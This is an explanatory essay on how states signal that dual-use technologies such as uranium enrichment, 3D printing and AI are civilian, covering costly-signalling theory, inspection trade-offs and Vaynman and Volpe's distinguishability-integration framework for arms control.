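# How states can signal that a dual-use technology is only for civilian use, and why rivals doubt them

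## Why promises of civilian use are doubted, and what makes a signal credible

Many technologies have both civilian and military uses, and a state that develops one for peaceful purposes usually wants other states to believe this. Uranium enrichment is the standard example of how hard it can be to convince them. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope uranium-235 in uranium. Most power reactors need a share of roughly 3 to 5 percent and a bomb needs about 90 percent, but the same kind of centrifuge can produce both. A foreign government therefore sees an enrichment plant as a source of both reactor fuel and the most critical ingredient of a nuclear weapon.

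A rival government can at least ask whether an enrichment plant makes sense as a source of reactor fuel. Fuhrmann (2015), in *How Leaders Assess Intentions Under Uncertainty*, a conference draft on how governments judge one another's nuclear programmes, points out that a country with few power reactors would do better to buy its fuel from an established producer such as France. Iran has enrichment plants but no large fleet of reactors, and many observers have concluded that the plants are meant for weapons. That inference is reasonable but not proof, because a government might distrust foreign suppliers, plan reactors it has yet to build, or want to keep the option of a bomb open without having decided to build one.

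Governments have misjudged such cases in both directions. In July 1972, a US State Department telegram reported that India had no plans for nuclear weapons and that no evidence pointed to a test. India was already preparing a test, which it carried out in 1974. In 2002, a US National Intelligence Estimate judged that Iraq had kept up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 and found no such programmes.

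### Dual use, latency and the security dilemma

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. Examples include rockets, centrifuges, fermenters, many chemical plants and artificial intelligence. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) argues that the broad abilities of large AI models make it easier to adapt a civilian model for military use, and so harder for one state to judge another's intentions.

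A state that cannot tell what a rival intends will often prepare for the more threatening possibility. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) is the classic account of this problem. In a security dilemma, much of what one state does for its own safety makes other states less safe, whether or not it means them any harm. One of Jervis's examples is the British navy before the First World War. Britain needed a fleet large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies, which threatened Germany's trade and colonies. Dual-use technology can cause the same problem even when a state isn't seeking safety. A state may want a power plant only for electricity, but its neighbour still has to consider what else the plant could make.

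In nuclear policy, the neighbour's worry is about latency, the capacity, within a civilian programme, to build a weapon. Fuhrmann counts a state as latent once it has at least one plant for enriching uranium or for reprocessing used reactor fuel to extract plutonium. A latent state may have broken no promise and may never break one, but it has shortened conversion, the step of turning a civilian capability into a military one.

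A promise of civilian use is the simplest signal a government can send, but it does little to reassure rivals by itself. A government that wants electricity will say that its programme is peaceful, but so will one that wants a bomb, since admitting that aim would invite sanctions or an attack. Political scientists call such a promise cheap talk, because it is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true, and so proves little. A government that announces it will seek a bomb is more believable because it risks those consequences by saying so. When Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, said in 1961 that Egypt would get atomic weapons at any cost if Israel did, foreign governments had reason to take note, although Nasser may also have been trying to please an Egyptian and Arab audience.

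### Who has to bear the cost

A costly signal is an act that is easier for a state with peaceful aims than for one with military aims. The word "costly" is a little misleading, since expense alone proves nothing. According to Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, the act has to be costly to a hypothetical dishonest sender, but an honest sender may lose nothing. Suppose two states each give up a planned enrichment plant and buy fuel abroad. The state that wanted electricity loses some money and independence, while the state that wanted a bomb loses its route to one, or at least several years. A rival sees the same act in both cases, and it is evidence of peaceful aims only because the rival should expect it far more often from peaceful states.

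Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. A state can sink costs by spending something at the outset that it cannot recover, or it can tie its hands by arranging to suffer a penalty later if it breaks its word. Reiter (2025) traces the idea of tying hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who in the 1950s was looking for ways to make American promises to defend distant allies believable.

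Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's pair differ in two respects at once. A sunk cost falls now, and it falls whatever the state does afterwards. The cost of tied hands falls later, and only on a state that reneges. Two properties with two values each allow four combinations, so two were missing. Quek called them instalment costs, which a state will pay in future regardless of its conduct, and reducible costs, which it pays now and can offset later by keeping its word. Applied to civilian intent, the four look like this:

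| | The state pays now | The state pays later |
|---|---|---|
| **Whatever it does afterwards** | Sunk cost: it abandons a half-built enrichment plant | Instalment cost: it houses permanent inspectors, year after year |
| **Depending on what it does afterwards** | Reducible cost: it hands over a deposit and gets it back after years of clean inspections | Tied hands: it joins a treaty whose members punish a breach |

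Real signals usually combine several mechanisms. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base abroad, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep an instalment cost. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most members forswear nuclear weapons and accept inspections, ties a government's hands by putting its reputation at stake, and also imposes the continuing burden of admitting foreign inspectors to its plants. Treaties can also work as commitments, which Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes from signals: a commitment changes what a government will want to do in future, while a signal reveals what it already wants. Scholars often confused the two before Fearon's paper, as Martin notes, and now usually treat them as alternatives. A commitment may be worth more to a rival worried about a neighbour that could build nuclear weapons.

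A state can stop its instalments, for example by sending permanent inspectors home. Quek argues that a rival should give such instalments full credit only if the state's hands are also tied, for instance by a penalty for expelling the inspectors.

### Quek's experiments

Whether people respond to the four kinds of cost in the way the theory supposes is an empirical matter. Quek tested it on 1,707 American adults, whom he recruited online in December 2017. Every participant read that Country X had threatened Country Z with war unless Z withdrew from a disputed territory. Quek then assigned each person at random to one of the four mechanisms and to one of three costs, 0, 2 or 10, on a scale where 10 meant extremely costly. In the version with sunk costs, for example, X had paid the amount and could not recover it whether or not it carried out the threat. In the version with reducible costs,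 X had paid the amount and would get it back if it did carry out the threat. Participants rated how likely X was to follow through, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely). The average ratings were:

| Mechanism | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment cost | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible cost | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

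For three of the mechanisms, a small cost did not raise credibility. Ratings were slightly lower at cost 2 than at cost 0, though the differences are within the range of chance. A small cost may even suggest that the sender is unwilling to pay a larger one, as Fearon had conjectured on theoretical grounds. Only reducible costs raised credibility at every step. Instalment costs did worst, with no statistically reliable gain between cost 0 and cost 10, which Quek attributes to people discounting future costs.

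Cheap talk, meanwhile, was not worthless. In the sunk-cost experiment 54 percent of those who read about a costless threat still found it credible.

Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between rows. A cost of zero is materially the same under all four mechanisms, but its ratings run from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone moved people by more than a point. A larger limitation is that Quek tested threats, which persuade by showing that a state is willing to fight, whereas an assurance of civilian use has to show that the state is not planning to. Still, the result makes a returnable deposit look more promising than its rarity in diplomacy suggests. It also implies that the running cost of permanent inspectors will not impress anyone much, though the case for inspectors has always rested on what they might find.

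### A worked example

Suppose that a state gains 5 units if its rival believes its aims are peaceful, perhaps through trade or the lifting of sanctions, and loses 1 by admitting inspectors. If nothing else is at stake, a peaceful state gains 4 overall by inviting them, and so does a cheat, meaning a state that runs a weapons programme behind the civilian one. Since both would invite inspectors, a rival that thought the two types equally likely beforehand has no reason to change its mind. Increasing the loss from inspections does not help. If the loss is 3, both types still invite inspectors, and if it is 6, neither does.

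Now let the inspectors find things. If a cheat loses 20 whenever they catch it, and they catch it with probability *d*, its expected gain from the invitation is

5 − 1 − 20*d*

This falls below zero once *d* exceeds 4/20, or 1 in 5. A peaceful state has nothing to hide and still gains 4, so above that point the invitation separates the two. (The sum lets the cheat keep the 5 it collected before exposure. If exposure wipes out that gain as well, the threshold drops to 16 percent.) More generally, where *B* is the value of belief, *c* the cost of admitting inspectors and *P* the penalty, cheating stops paying when

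*d* > (*B* − *c*) / *P*

Mediocre inspectors can be enough if the penalty is heavy, but with a penalty below 4, even inspectors who caught every cheat would deter none. The detection rate needed to deter cheating also rises with the value of the prize. If a few years of cover for a bomb programme are worth 15 to a state, inspectors have to catch it more than 70 percent of the time. This is a problem because the states that most want a weapon are the ones a rival most needs to deter.

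A rival rarely knows these values, so it can't assume that every cheat has refused inspection. It has to judge how likely a state that passes inspection is to be peaceful. Suppose 100 states let inspectors in, 50 of them peaceful and 50 cheating, and the inspectors never raise a false alarm. If they catch half the cheats, 25 cheats pass along with the 50 peaceful states, so a state that passes has a 50 in 75, or 67 percent, chance of being peaceful. If they catch 90 percent of the cheats, only 5 pass, and the chance rises to 50 in 55, or 91 percent. The result also depends heavily on what the rival believed before the inspection. If it had thought there was only a 10 percent chance that the state was peaceful, a clean result from the better inspection would raise that to only 53 percent.

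Whether 67 percent is enough depends on what the rival stands to lose. Jervis holds that the security dilemma is driven mainly by the fear of exploitation, and that states find it easier to trust when they can survive being cheated. If the rival would lose five times as much by trusting a cheat as it would gain by trusting a peaceful state, it should trust only when the probability of peaceful intent is above 5 in 6, or about 83 percent. Only the inspection with the higher catch rate meets that threshold. A second clean result at the lower catch rate would raise 67 percent to 80, but only if the second inspection had an independent chance of finding the cheat. Inspectors who return to the declared plant every month learn nothing more about forbidden work at a site they never visit.

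### Present use, hidden activity, future intentions

A single number for trust therefore leaves out too much. Three different doubts recur in almost every dispute over a civilian programme, and evidence that settles one may not settle the others.

A rival may doubt the present use of a facility it already knows about. In the early 1990s, press reports revealed that Algeria had a reactor built with Chinese help, and officials in Washington disagreed about its purpose. In an assessment cited by Fuhrmann, the State Department concluded that it lacked the information to say whether Algeria had decided on a military programme. Verification means checking, by inspection, instruments or intelligence, that a declared use is the real one. It works best against this kind of doubt, because inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium and account for the material going in and out.

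Suspicions are harder to dispel when a rival accepts that the declared plant is civilian but suspects that a hidden one exists. The accused state would have to prove that no such plant exists, and a search that finds nothing is persuasive only to the extent that it would have found a plant if there were one. In 1972, American officials had no evidence of an Indian nuclear test, but they gave that lack of evidence more weight than their sources justified.

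Rivals can doubt a state's future intentions even when inspection is perfect. Jervis points out that leaders who sincerely want to keep the peace cannot bind themselves or their successors to go on wanting it. An inspection system cannot guarantee against such a change, he writes, but it can relieve immediate worries and give warning of coming dangers. The warning is more useful the longer a state would need to convert its plants to weapons work. If conversion takes two years and inspectors would notice within a month, a rival has time to respond, but if it takes two weeks, the state could finish before they notice.

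A rival can look for evidence of how a state uses a technology now and whether it is hiding other activity, but no instrument can measure whether the state will keep that use civilian in the future.

### Why reassurance is harder than threatening

Most research on costly signals concerns threats. Yoder argues that reassurance is systematically harder, partly because a state whose power is growing has good reason to behave well while it is still weak, whatever its long-run aims. Bad behaviour would provoke stronger states into holding it back. Yoder's example is China in the early 2000s. It had shown little ambition to overturn the existing order, but American observers knew that a China with such ambitions would have behaved in much the same way, so they could infer little about its aims from its good conduct.

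Even honest states have trouble signaling peaceful intent without harming their own interests. A state that means its threat can publicly stake its reputation on it and lose nothing, since it expects to follow through. Few signals of peaceful intent are as harmless to an honest sender. A government that gives up a military option to calm one rival also gives it up against every other enemy, and peaceful governments may refuse for that reason alone. Their refusal makes deception easier, because cheats then have only weak signals to imitate. Voters do little to make assurances more credible. Publics often care more about looking firm than about keeping promises of restraint to an adversary, and Yoder cites experiments in which leaders who broke an assurance were hurt less politically than leaders who backed down from a threat, or not hurt at all. He claims only that reassurance faces barriers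 that threats do not, not that it is impossible.

One remedy is to begin with small steps. The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled this approach, and Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested his model in the laboratory in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Each of two players is either benign, preferring mutual cooperation to taking advantage of the other, or hostile, with the reverse preference, and neither knows the other's type. They play twice, and the stakes of the first round can vary. If those stakes are trivial, a hostile player will cooperate to gain the other's trust for the second round, but if they are very high, even a benign player will not risk cooperating. Kydd showed that, however low the initial trust, there is always a range in between where benign players cooperate and hostile ones do not. With the payoffs in Yoder and Haynes, when each player gives the other a 20 percent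 chance of being benign, that range runs from 40 to about 67 percent of the second-round stakes.

Reassurance worked much less well among human players than the theory predicts. Benign players recognised one another best at intermediate stakes, as the model predicts, but even then cooperative moves left considerable doubt, and pairs of benign players often ended up competing. Cooperation was also markedly rarer when initial trust was low, although Kydd argues that smaller opening stakes should make up for low trust. For rivals with a long history of suspicion, this is probably the most discouraging result in the experimental literature.

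### How rivals read the signals they get

How credible a signal seems also depends heavily on the prior views of the people who receive it. *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, 2018) reports a survey experiment on members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament. Both sunk costs and tied hands affected how resolved the politicians thought a foreign state was, so the theory describes real decision-makers to some degree. But the politicians differed widely in how much credit they gave the same signal. Their general outlook on foreign policy, rather than their military or political experience, explained the differences.

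People seem to need more evidence to believe a conciliatory signal than a hostile one. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022), a survey experiment on a representative sample of Americans, found that people took the mobilisation of a small part of an army as credible evidence of hostility, while the withdrawal of even a large part did not persuade them of goodwill. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun 2019) found a related pattern in American reactions to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, in which costly signals mostly reassured those who needed reassurance least.

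Governments judge promises of civilian use in committee, which may make their doubts worse. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals and revised them less in response to new information. Asking people to imagine the other side's point of view does not reliably help either. In paired experiments in China and the United States, *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, 2024) found that it often pushed respondents towards escalation.

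All of these are surveys and laboratory tasks. Fuhrmann looked for the same effects in the historical record by examining which nuclear-capable states other countries had targeted in military disputes. NPT membership, heavy investment in nuclear energy and public statements of interest in a bomb made no detectable difference, but states led by former rebels were significantly more likely to become targets. The measure is crude, because a government can doubt a neighbour's word for decades without starting a military dispute over it, and the paper is a draft. The results are still evidence against assuming that a signal will persuade rivals if it is costly in theory.

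### Openness and secrecy

In the worked example, a state lost a fixed 1 by admitting inspectors. In practice, the loss grows with how much the inspectors can see. Someone with enough access to confirm that an enrichment plant makes only reactor fuel may also learn where a bomb would do the most damage, or how the centrifuges work, which is valuable to commercial competitors and would-be proliferators. More access therefore makes cheating easier to detect but also increases an honest state's loss. Once that loss passes 5, the honest state also refuses inspectors, so refusal is no longer evidence of guilt.

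*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), applies the four mechanisms to AI. Public pledges to test models would tie hands, and spending on test facilities would be a sunk cost. Instalment costs could include continuing verification or accounts of how data centres use their AI chips. For reducible costs, the brief proposes investment in models whose workings people can interpret. Some of these signals would be better evidence of seriousness about safety than of civilian intent, since a test facility is at least as useful to a military laboratory as to a civilian one. The brief acknowledges that transparency for the sake of signalling conflicts with privacy and security, and it advises governments to consider how and through which channels to reveal a capability, as well as whether to reveal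 it.

That advice is more useful for some technologies than for others. How much an inspector must see to reach a verdict depends on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, a property that the political scientist Tristan Volpe calls distinguishability.

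## Volpe and Vaynman: how a technology's features limit what can be shown

### From offence and defence to civilian and military

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is milder when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, because a state can then protect itself without appearing to plan an attack. That distinction is little help to a government worried about a neighbour's enrichment plant, which is not a weapon. In *Dual-use Distinguishability*, Volpe (2019) instead distinguishes between civilian and military uses, which a new invention can make easier or harder to tell apart.

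Volpe's example is 3D printing, which builds an object in layers from a digital file instead of cutting it from a larger block, as older machine tools do. The American nuclear weapons laboratories were already adopting it for weapon components, and civil firms such as GE Hitachi and Russia's Rosatom were adopting it for their supply chains. A country that buys such printers for its nuclear industry could therefore intend to use them for either civilian work or weapons.

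3D printing could make weapons work easier to hide. Inspectors can learn a lot from the moulds and special tools in an ordinary factory, but less from a printer, which can switch from one part to another without retooling. The digital files also contain much of the know-how that skilled machinists once supplied, and people can email these files across borders, which export controls on physical goods don't cover. Volpe describes an inspector who makes a routine visit to a company that prints reactor fuel and finds a file for a plutonium sphere. The company says the file is for an experiment unrelated to weapons. It isn't clear whether the country has broken the NPT, because the treaty forbids making nuclear weapons but doesn't list the activities that count as making them.

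The same technology could also make a weapons programme easier to detect. Manufacturers already fit industrial printers with sensors that collect data for business purposes. If suppliers shared this data with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear plants, the two could track machines and sensitive files from seller to user and learn what ordinary civilian production looks like. Peaceful programmes would have commercial reasons to join the system, while a weapons programme would stand out by not joining or by showing unusual production patterns. Volpe urges industry and governments to start cooperating on this while the technology is still spreading.

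Volpe knew of no public evidence that a secret weapons programme had used 3D printing, and his article develops a theory without testing it. He accepts that printing may well make no difference, since states have long been able to make centrifuge parts in simple machine shops. On his account, a new technology worsens suspicion only if it makes weapons quicker, easier or more secret to build and makes civilian and military work harder to tell apart. If it speeds up weapons work but makes the two easier to tell apart, a peaceful state can increase its latency without alarming others.

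### Why honest states refuse inspectors

Digital records reassure a rival only if the state agrees to share them, and states are often reluctant to share much less. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that openness harms even an honest state, mainly by revealing its military secrets to inspectors. They use this to explain why states rarely agree to limit arms, although limits would save a great deal of money (the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016). The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but enough inspection would remove that fear, so a full explanation has to account for why states don't accept enough inspection.

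They set this out in a model with one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. If the discounting of future gains is left out, the first state will keep to a deal when

(*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*

Here *λ* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, *k* is the cost of the effort, and *G* is how much better off the state would be if it succeeded than if it were caught and punished. *S* is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war, so it is also the most that the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. *τ* is the chance that monitoring exposes an effort that has not yet succeeded. (A successful effort becomes public anyway, since a newly armed state wants others to know.) The left side is the reward that a cheating state could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the state's expected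 gain from cheating.

A more valuable weapon requires closer inspection, as in the earlier worked example. With invented values of 0.1 for *λ*, 10 for *S* and 1 for *k*, monitoring has to catch at least 44 percent of unfinished efforts if *G* is 60, and at least 89 percent if *G* is 100.

This sets a minimum amount of inspection. Coe and Vaynman's main contribution is to add a maximum. As inspectors see more, the watching state learns more about how to win a war against the host, and it cannot commit to not using what it learns. Beyond some point, it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. A deal is possible only when the minimum is below the maximum. Without the maximum, the two sides could always reach a deal, however quickly and decisively a cheater could arm, because the host would have no reason to refuse even the closest inspection.

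After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq could not give inspectors enough access to show that it had suspended its weapons programmes without endangering the regime. By 1996 it had suspended them, yet it still obstructed inspectors. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that inspectors needed to investigate the office that guarded Saddam Hussein's life, because it had also hidden the weapons programmes, and to search his palaces, which were big enough to conceal weapons work. The United States was meanwhile supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials mistook the refusals for a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. Fuller access would have shown that the programmes were suspended,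 but it would not have settled every doubt, because Iraq planned to restart them once sanctions ended.

An honest state may also want to hide weakness. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspection of its land and air forces partly because inspectors would have discovered how low its stocks were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of this, it would have had reason to doubt Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. Battleships, by contrast, took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep count. The great powers limited them without inspectors in the Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930.

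Negotiators can sometimes reduce the security risks of inspection by designing it better. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections at any time and in any place to verify a ban on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but American officials later concluded that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 worked because the two sides found a narrower method. At one production plant, for example, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. Coe and Vaynman add that a neutral inspectorate could help by reporting only whether a state has complied, as long as neither side can plant spies in it.

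They also observe that the problem depends partly on the state, since an open society has fewer secrets to lose, and partly on the technology. Vaynman then analyzed the role of technology with Volpe.

### Distinguishability and integration

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe combine Volpe's distinguishability with integration, which is how widely a state's armed forces and economy use a technology. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, low distinguishability raises the minimum transparency needed to detect cheating, and high integration lowers the maximum a state can allow without endangering its security.

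Vaynman and Volpe judge distinguishability by four attributes:

- Physical form. A battleship has large guns and heavy armour that no cargo ship carries. Some lethal microbes also have peaceful uses, and nobody can identify them by looking at the outside of a building.
- Development path. Combat aircraft and airliners grew apart because air forces wanted speed and agility while airlines wanted range, payload and comfort. A nuclear weapons programme can follow the same path as an energy programme until it starts work on the weapon itself.
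- Deployment pattern. An air-defence radar usually stands near missile launchers and command posts, and its crew may camouflage it. A civilian radar typically operates alone and in the open.
- Conversion speed. A civilian transport helicopter cannot readily become a gunship, because the recoil and blast of heavy weapons could damage it unless its designers had strengthened the airframe. Crews can fit light weapons to some transport helicopters quickly, which makes those models harder to classify.

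When a technology scores high on one attribute and low on another, the analyst has to decide which matters more.

Integration has two attributes, which Vaynman and Volpe adapted from economists' work on general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and the computer. The first is the range of military and civilian uses. The second is marginal cost, the cost of making and fielding one more unit, which matters because cheap technologies spread. Small drones are highly integrated because they have many uses and are cheap. Nuclear technology has low integration because it is expensive and has only a few uses, though they are important.

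High integration makes inspection risky because inspectors learn about things outside the agreement. Suppose two states agree to limit armed drones. An inspector who examines one may find a weakness that it shares with unarmed reconnaissance drones, and may see whatever else the host keeps at the same base. Visits to civilian drone factories could also reveal the design of a commercially valuable power system, or show which factories could switch to military production in wartime and would therefore be worth bombing. Nuclear plants usually stand apart from other military and industrial sites, so an inspector can learn almost everything about a country's reactors without learning much about its other military equipment, such as tanks.

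The central step in the argument is that low distinguishability increases how much inspection a rival needs, while high integration increases the harm each inspection does to the host. In the previous section's worked example, an honest state gained 5 if its rival believed it. Suppose that inspectors need 1 visit to reach an acceptable catch rate when military use is easy to recognise and 10 when it is hard, and that the host loses 0.4 per visit for a niche technology and 4 for one in use everywhere. The host's total loss is then 0.4 with neither problem, 4 with one of them and 40 with both. An honest state would accept a loss of 4 to gain 5, but not a loss of 40. Real losses need not multiply so neatly, but this is roughly why Vaynman and Volpe think that states can usually manage either problem alone but not the two together.

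The two properties produce four zones:

| Zone | Distinguishability | Integration | What the theory expects | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive zone | High | Low | Few technical obstacles to an agreement | Long-range rockets since 1970 |
| Detection constraint | Low | Low | Intrusive inspection of a narrow set of activities | Nuclear technology since 1945 |
| Disclosure constraint | High | High | Monitoring from outside, or inspection within strict limits | Naval vessels since 1869 |
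| Dead zone | Low | High | No agreement that states can verify | Cyber weapons since 1969 |

Vaynman and Volpe wrote about arms control treaties, but much of their reasoning also applies to a state that wants to convince a rival that its programme is civilian. Such a state has to supply the same evidence and takes the same risk by doing so. The main difference is that it can also give up the capability, as the two states in the earlier example did when they abandoned their enrichment plants, and then it has much less to prove.

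### Testing the theory on 24 technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on every technology that, by their definition, states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. No accepted list exists, so they compiled one from earlier studies and government lists and checked it against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. The list has 24 technologies. Five of them (biological weapons, drones, firearms, rockets and space systems) changed so much that they count each as two episodes, for a total of 29.

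Volpe and Vaynman rated each episode high or low on distinguishability and integration, rating integration separately for the armed forces and the civilian economy. They then searched treaties, failed negotiations and internal government records for signs that detection or disclosure problems had shaped the outcome. Whether a treaty supports the theory depends on whether its monitoring provisions, or the reasons for its failure, fit what the theory predicts for that zone.

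A count of the article's table of episodes gives these results:

| Zone | Episodes | Strong support | Moderate support | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive zone | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Detection constraint | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Disclosure constraint | 16 | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Dead zone | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 29 | 23 | 1 | 5 |

Vaynman and Volpe coded no episode as contradicting the theory. They coded one, biological technology since 1953, as moderate support. It is the only case in the dead zone with a treaty, and that treaty has no verification system. Two of the neutral episodes, early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, involve weapons that states had other reasons not to limit. The other three neutral episodes (airships, railcars and torpedoes) involve limits that the winners of a war imposed on the losers.

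Limits imposed on a defeated state are hard to interpret because it cannot refuse inspectors. After the First World War, Allied inspectors had to check about 7,000 German factories, many of which could produce both military and commercial goods. In the article's online appendix, Vaynman and Volpe cite the historian Richard Shuster's finding that the firm Rheinmetall made artillery disguised as railway work. The inspectors responded with repeated surprise visits, which an undefeated Germany would hardly have accepted.

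The evidence is most detailed for the disclosure zone, because there the theory predicts the form of a treaty as well as its existence. In eight cases, states relied entirely on their own intelligence services to check compliance. In seven others, they allowed inspectors in but restricted them. Under the Korean armistice of 1953, inspection teams could count weapons only at designated ports of entry. The INF Treaty allowed highly intrusive inspections but ended them after a set period, so that neither side had to keep its bases open to the other indefinitely.

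### How far to trust the result

The high score of 23 out of 29 depends on a long series of judgements. The codebook sets no numerical thresholds, and coders decide which attribute matters most for each technology. The coders also knew the outcomes, which is unavoidable when studying well-known treaties.

Some of these judgements are open to question. Chemical technology and biological technology since 1953 have identical ratings, as both are hard to tell apart and have low military and high civilian integration. Vaynman and Volpe nevertheless place chemistry in the detection zone and biology in the dead zone. They justify placing chemistry there by saying that chemical weapons have only a niche role in armed forces, but they describe biological weapons in the same way. How well the theory fits the evidence depends on these placements. Chemical weapons have a treaty with intrusive inspections,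 which would count against the theory if chemistry were in the dead zone. If biology were in the detection zone, states should have managed to inspect it. The two properties, as coded, cannot explain why the outcomes differ.

Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian fixed-wing aircraft as easy to tell apart throughout 1903 to 2020, but officials between the wars found it harder. Coe and Vaynman quote a 1921 British document on "the narrow line between commercial and military aviation" and report that the United States ruled out direct limits on military aircraft because nobody could verify where the civilian industry ended. If interwar aircraft were coded as hard to tell apart, they would move to the dead zone, where the failure to limit them would also support the theory. Because either coding would confirm the theory, the case is weak evidence for it.

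Part of the disagreement is probably about whether to compare finished products or the capacity to make them. A fighter of 1935 did not look much like an airliner, but a factory that made one could switch to making the other. The ratings for aircraft are based mainly on the finished machines, whereas the rating for nuclear technology is based on the capacity to produce bomb material. A rival that doubts a promise of civilian use is usually worried about capacity, and by that standard several conventional weapons would look harder to distinguish from civilian technology than their ratings suggest.

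The cases are also unevenly distributed, with more than half in the disclosure zone. The claim that prospects are best in the permissive zone rests on two episodes. The dead zone has five cases, and in four of them the evidence is the absence of a treaty, which can have many causes. Motor vehicles count as strong support because states never agreed to limit them, but hypersonic vehicles, which also have no agreement, count as neutral. The difference depends on whether states would have wanted a deal if they could have verified it, which is hard to establish when no deal was made.

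Politics could explain some of the same outcomes. A government may refuse limits on cyber weapons because it expects to use them better than its rivals. Vaynman and Volpe deliberately hold such factors constant, and they do not claim that technology alone decides whether states cooperate. They argue that political explanations cannot account for failures where both sides saw a benefit in restraint, as in the American and Soviet talks on anti-satellite weapons. They also suggest that politics may matter most where technology presents few obstacles. China, for instance, may refuse any arms control until it has caught up with the United States, but even after that they would expect an agreement on ballistic missiles to be easier than one on cyber weapons. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a publication on defence and foreign policy, finds that states have managed arms control in tense periods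 as well as calmer ones, so hostility alone does not rule it out.

The two articles that Vaynman co-wrote also explain one of the main cases differently. Coe and Vaynman credit spy satellites with making the first limits on American and Soviet long-range missiles possible, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to changes in the rockets themselves. These explanations are compatible, since a satellite helps only if there is a difference to photograph. But they show how hard it is to separate a technology's features from the quality of the instruments that observe it.

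The documents support the basic mechanism well, and none of these objections undermines it. American officials wrote in the 1980s that they could not verify a ban on anti-satellite weapons without inspections, and that inspections would disclose more than they could accept. The objections do weaken the claim that two ratings are enough to predict what states will agree on.

### The forecast for AI

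Vaynman and Volpe end by predicting that AI will fall in the dead zone. They expect military AI systems to be indistinguishable from civilian ones, with any sign of their purpose hidden in the code, so inspectors would need access to each system's inner workings. They also expect armed forces and companies to build AI into so many other things that states will refuse this access, for fear of exposing weapons or commercial products that no agreement covers. International controls on military AI would then fail even if uncertainty about its effects had faded, the rivals were equally strong, and both wanted restraint.

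This goes beyond what Vaynman and Volpe tested, because their sample includes only weapons and weapon platforms. It leaves out components, support systems, means of production and enabling technologies, which improve weapons without being weapons themselves. They call AI an enabling technology, so their rules would have excluded it.

Vaynman and Volpe have a good reason for excluding these technologies. In the appendix, they rate a dozen of them, and they judge most, including semiconductors and high-performance computers, to be highly integrated, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart. States have never agreed to limit these, so including them would have made the theory look even more successful. Vaynman and Volpe decided that this would be misleading, because states had little to gain from limiting them. For the same reason, we can learn less about AI from the history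 of enabling technologies. If states never seriously tried to limit electricity, the absence of a treaty on it doesn't show what would happen if they tried to limit AI.

The forecast still has some support in the sample. Cyber weapons and drones since 2006 are probably the cases most similar to military AI, and both are in the dead zone. But the forecast applies only to agreements in which inspectors have to tell a military system from a civilian one by examining it. Negotiators can sometimes find a narrower thing to check, as with the sensor used to verify the INF Treaty. Vaynman and Volpe returned to AI in a 2025 chapter on how an arms race might motivate governance.

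In the 2023 article, Vaynman and Volpe advise regulating behaviour where states cannot verify limits on capability. To check compliance with a rule about behaviour, a rival has to observe the effects of an action, such as an attack, rather than the development or possession of the means. One precedent in their data is the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which restricted the use of chemical and biological weapons in battle, the activity that other states could most easily see. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge the drawback that a state can respond to a violation only after the damage is done.

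This advice only partly helps a government that wants to prove its AI is civilian. The government can keep to a rule against certain attacks, and its rivals can gradually build up a record of its conduct. But, as with Yoder's rising powers, good conduct so far is weak evidence of long-term aims.

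## Rockets and spacecraft: one became easier to tell apart, the other harder

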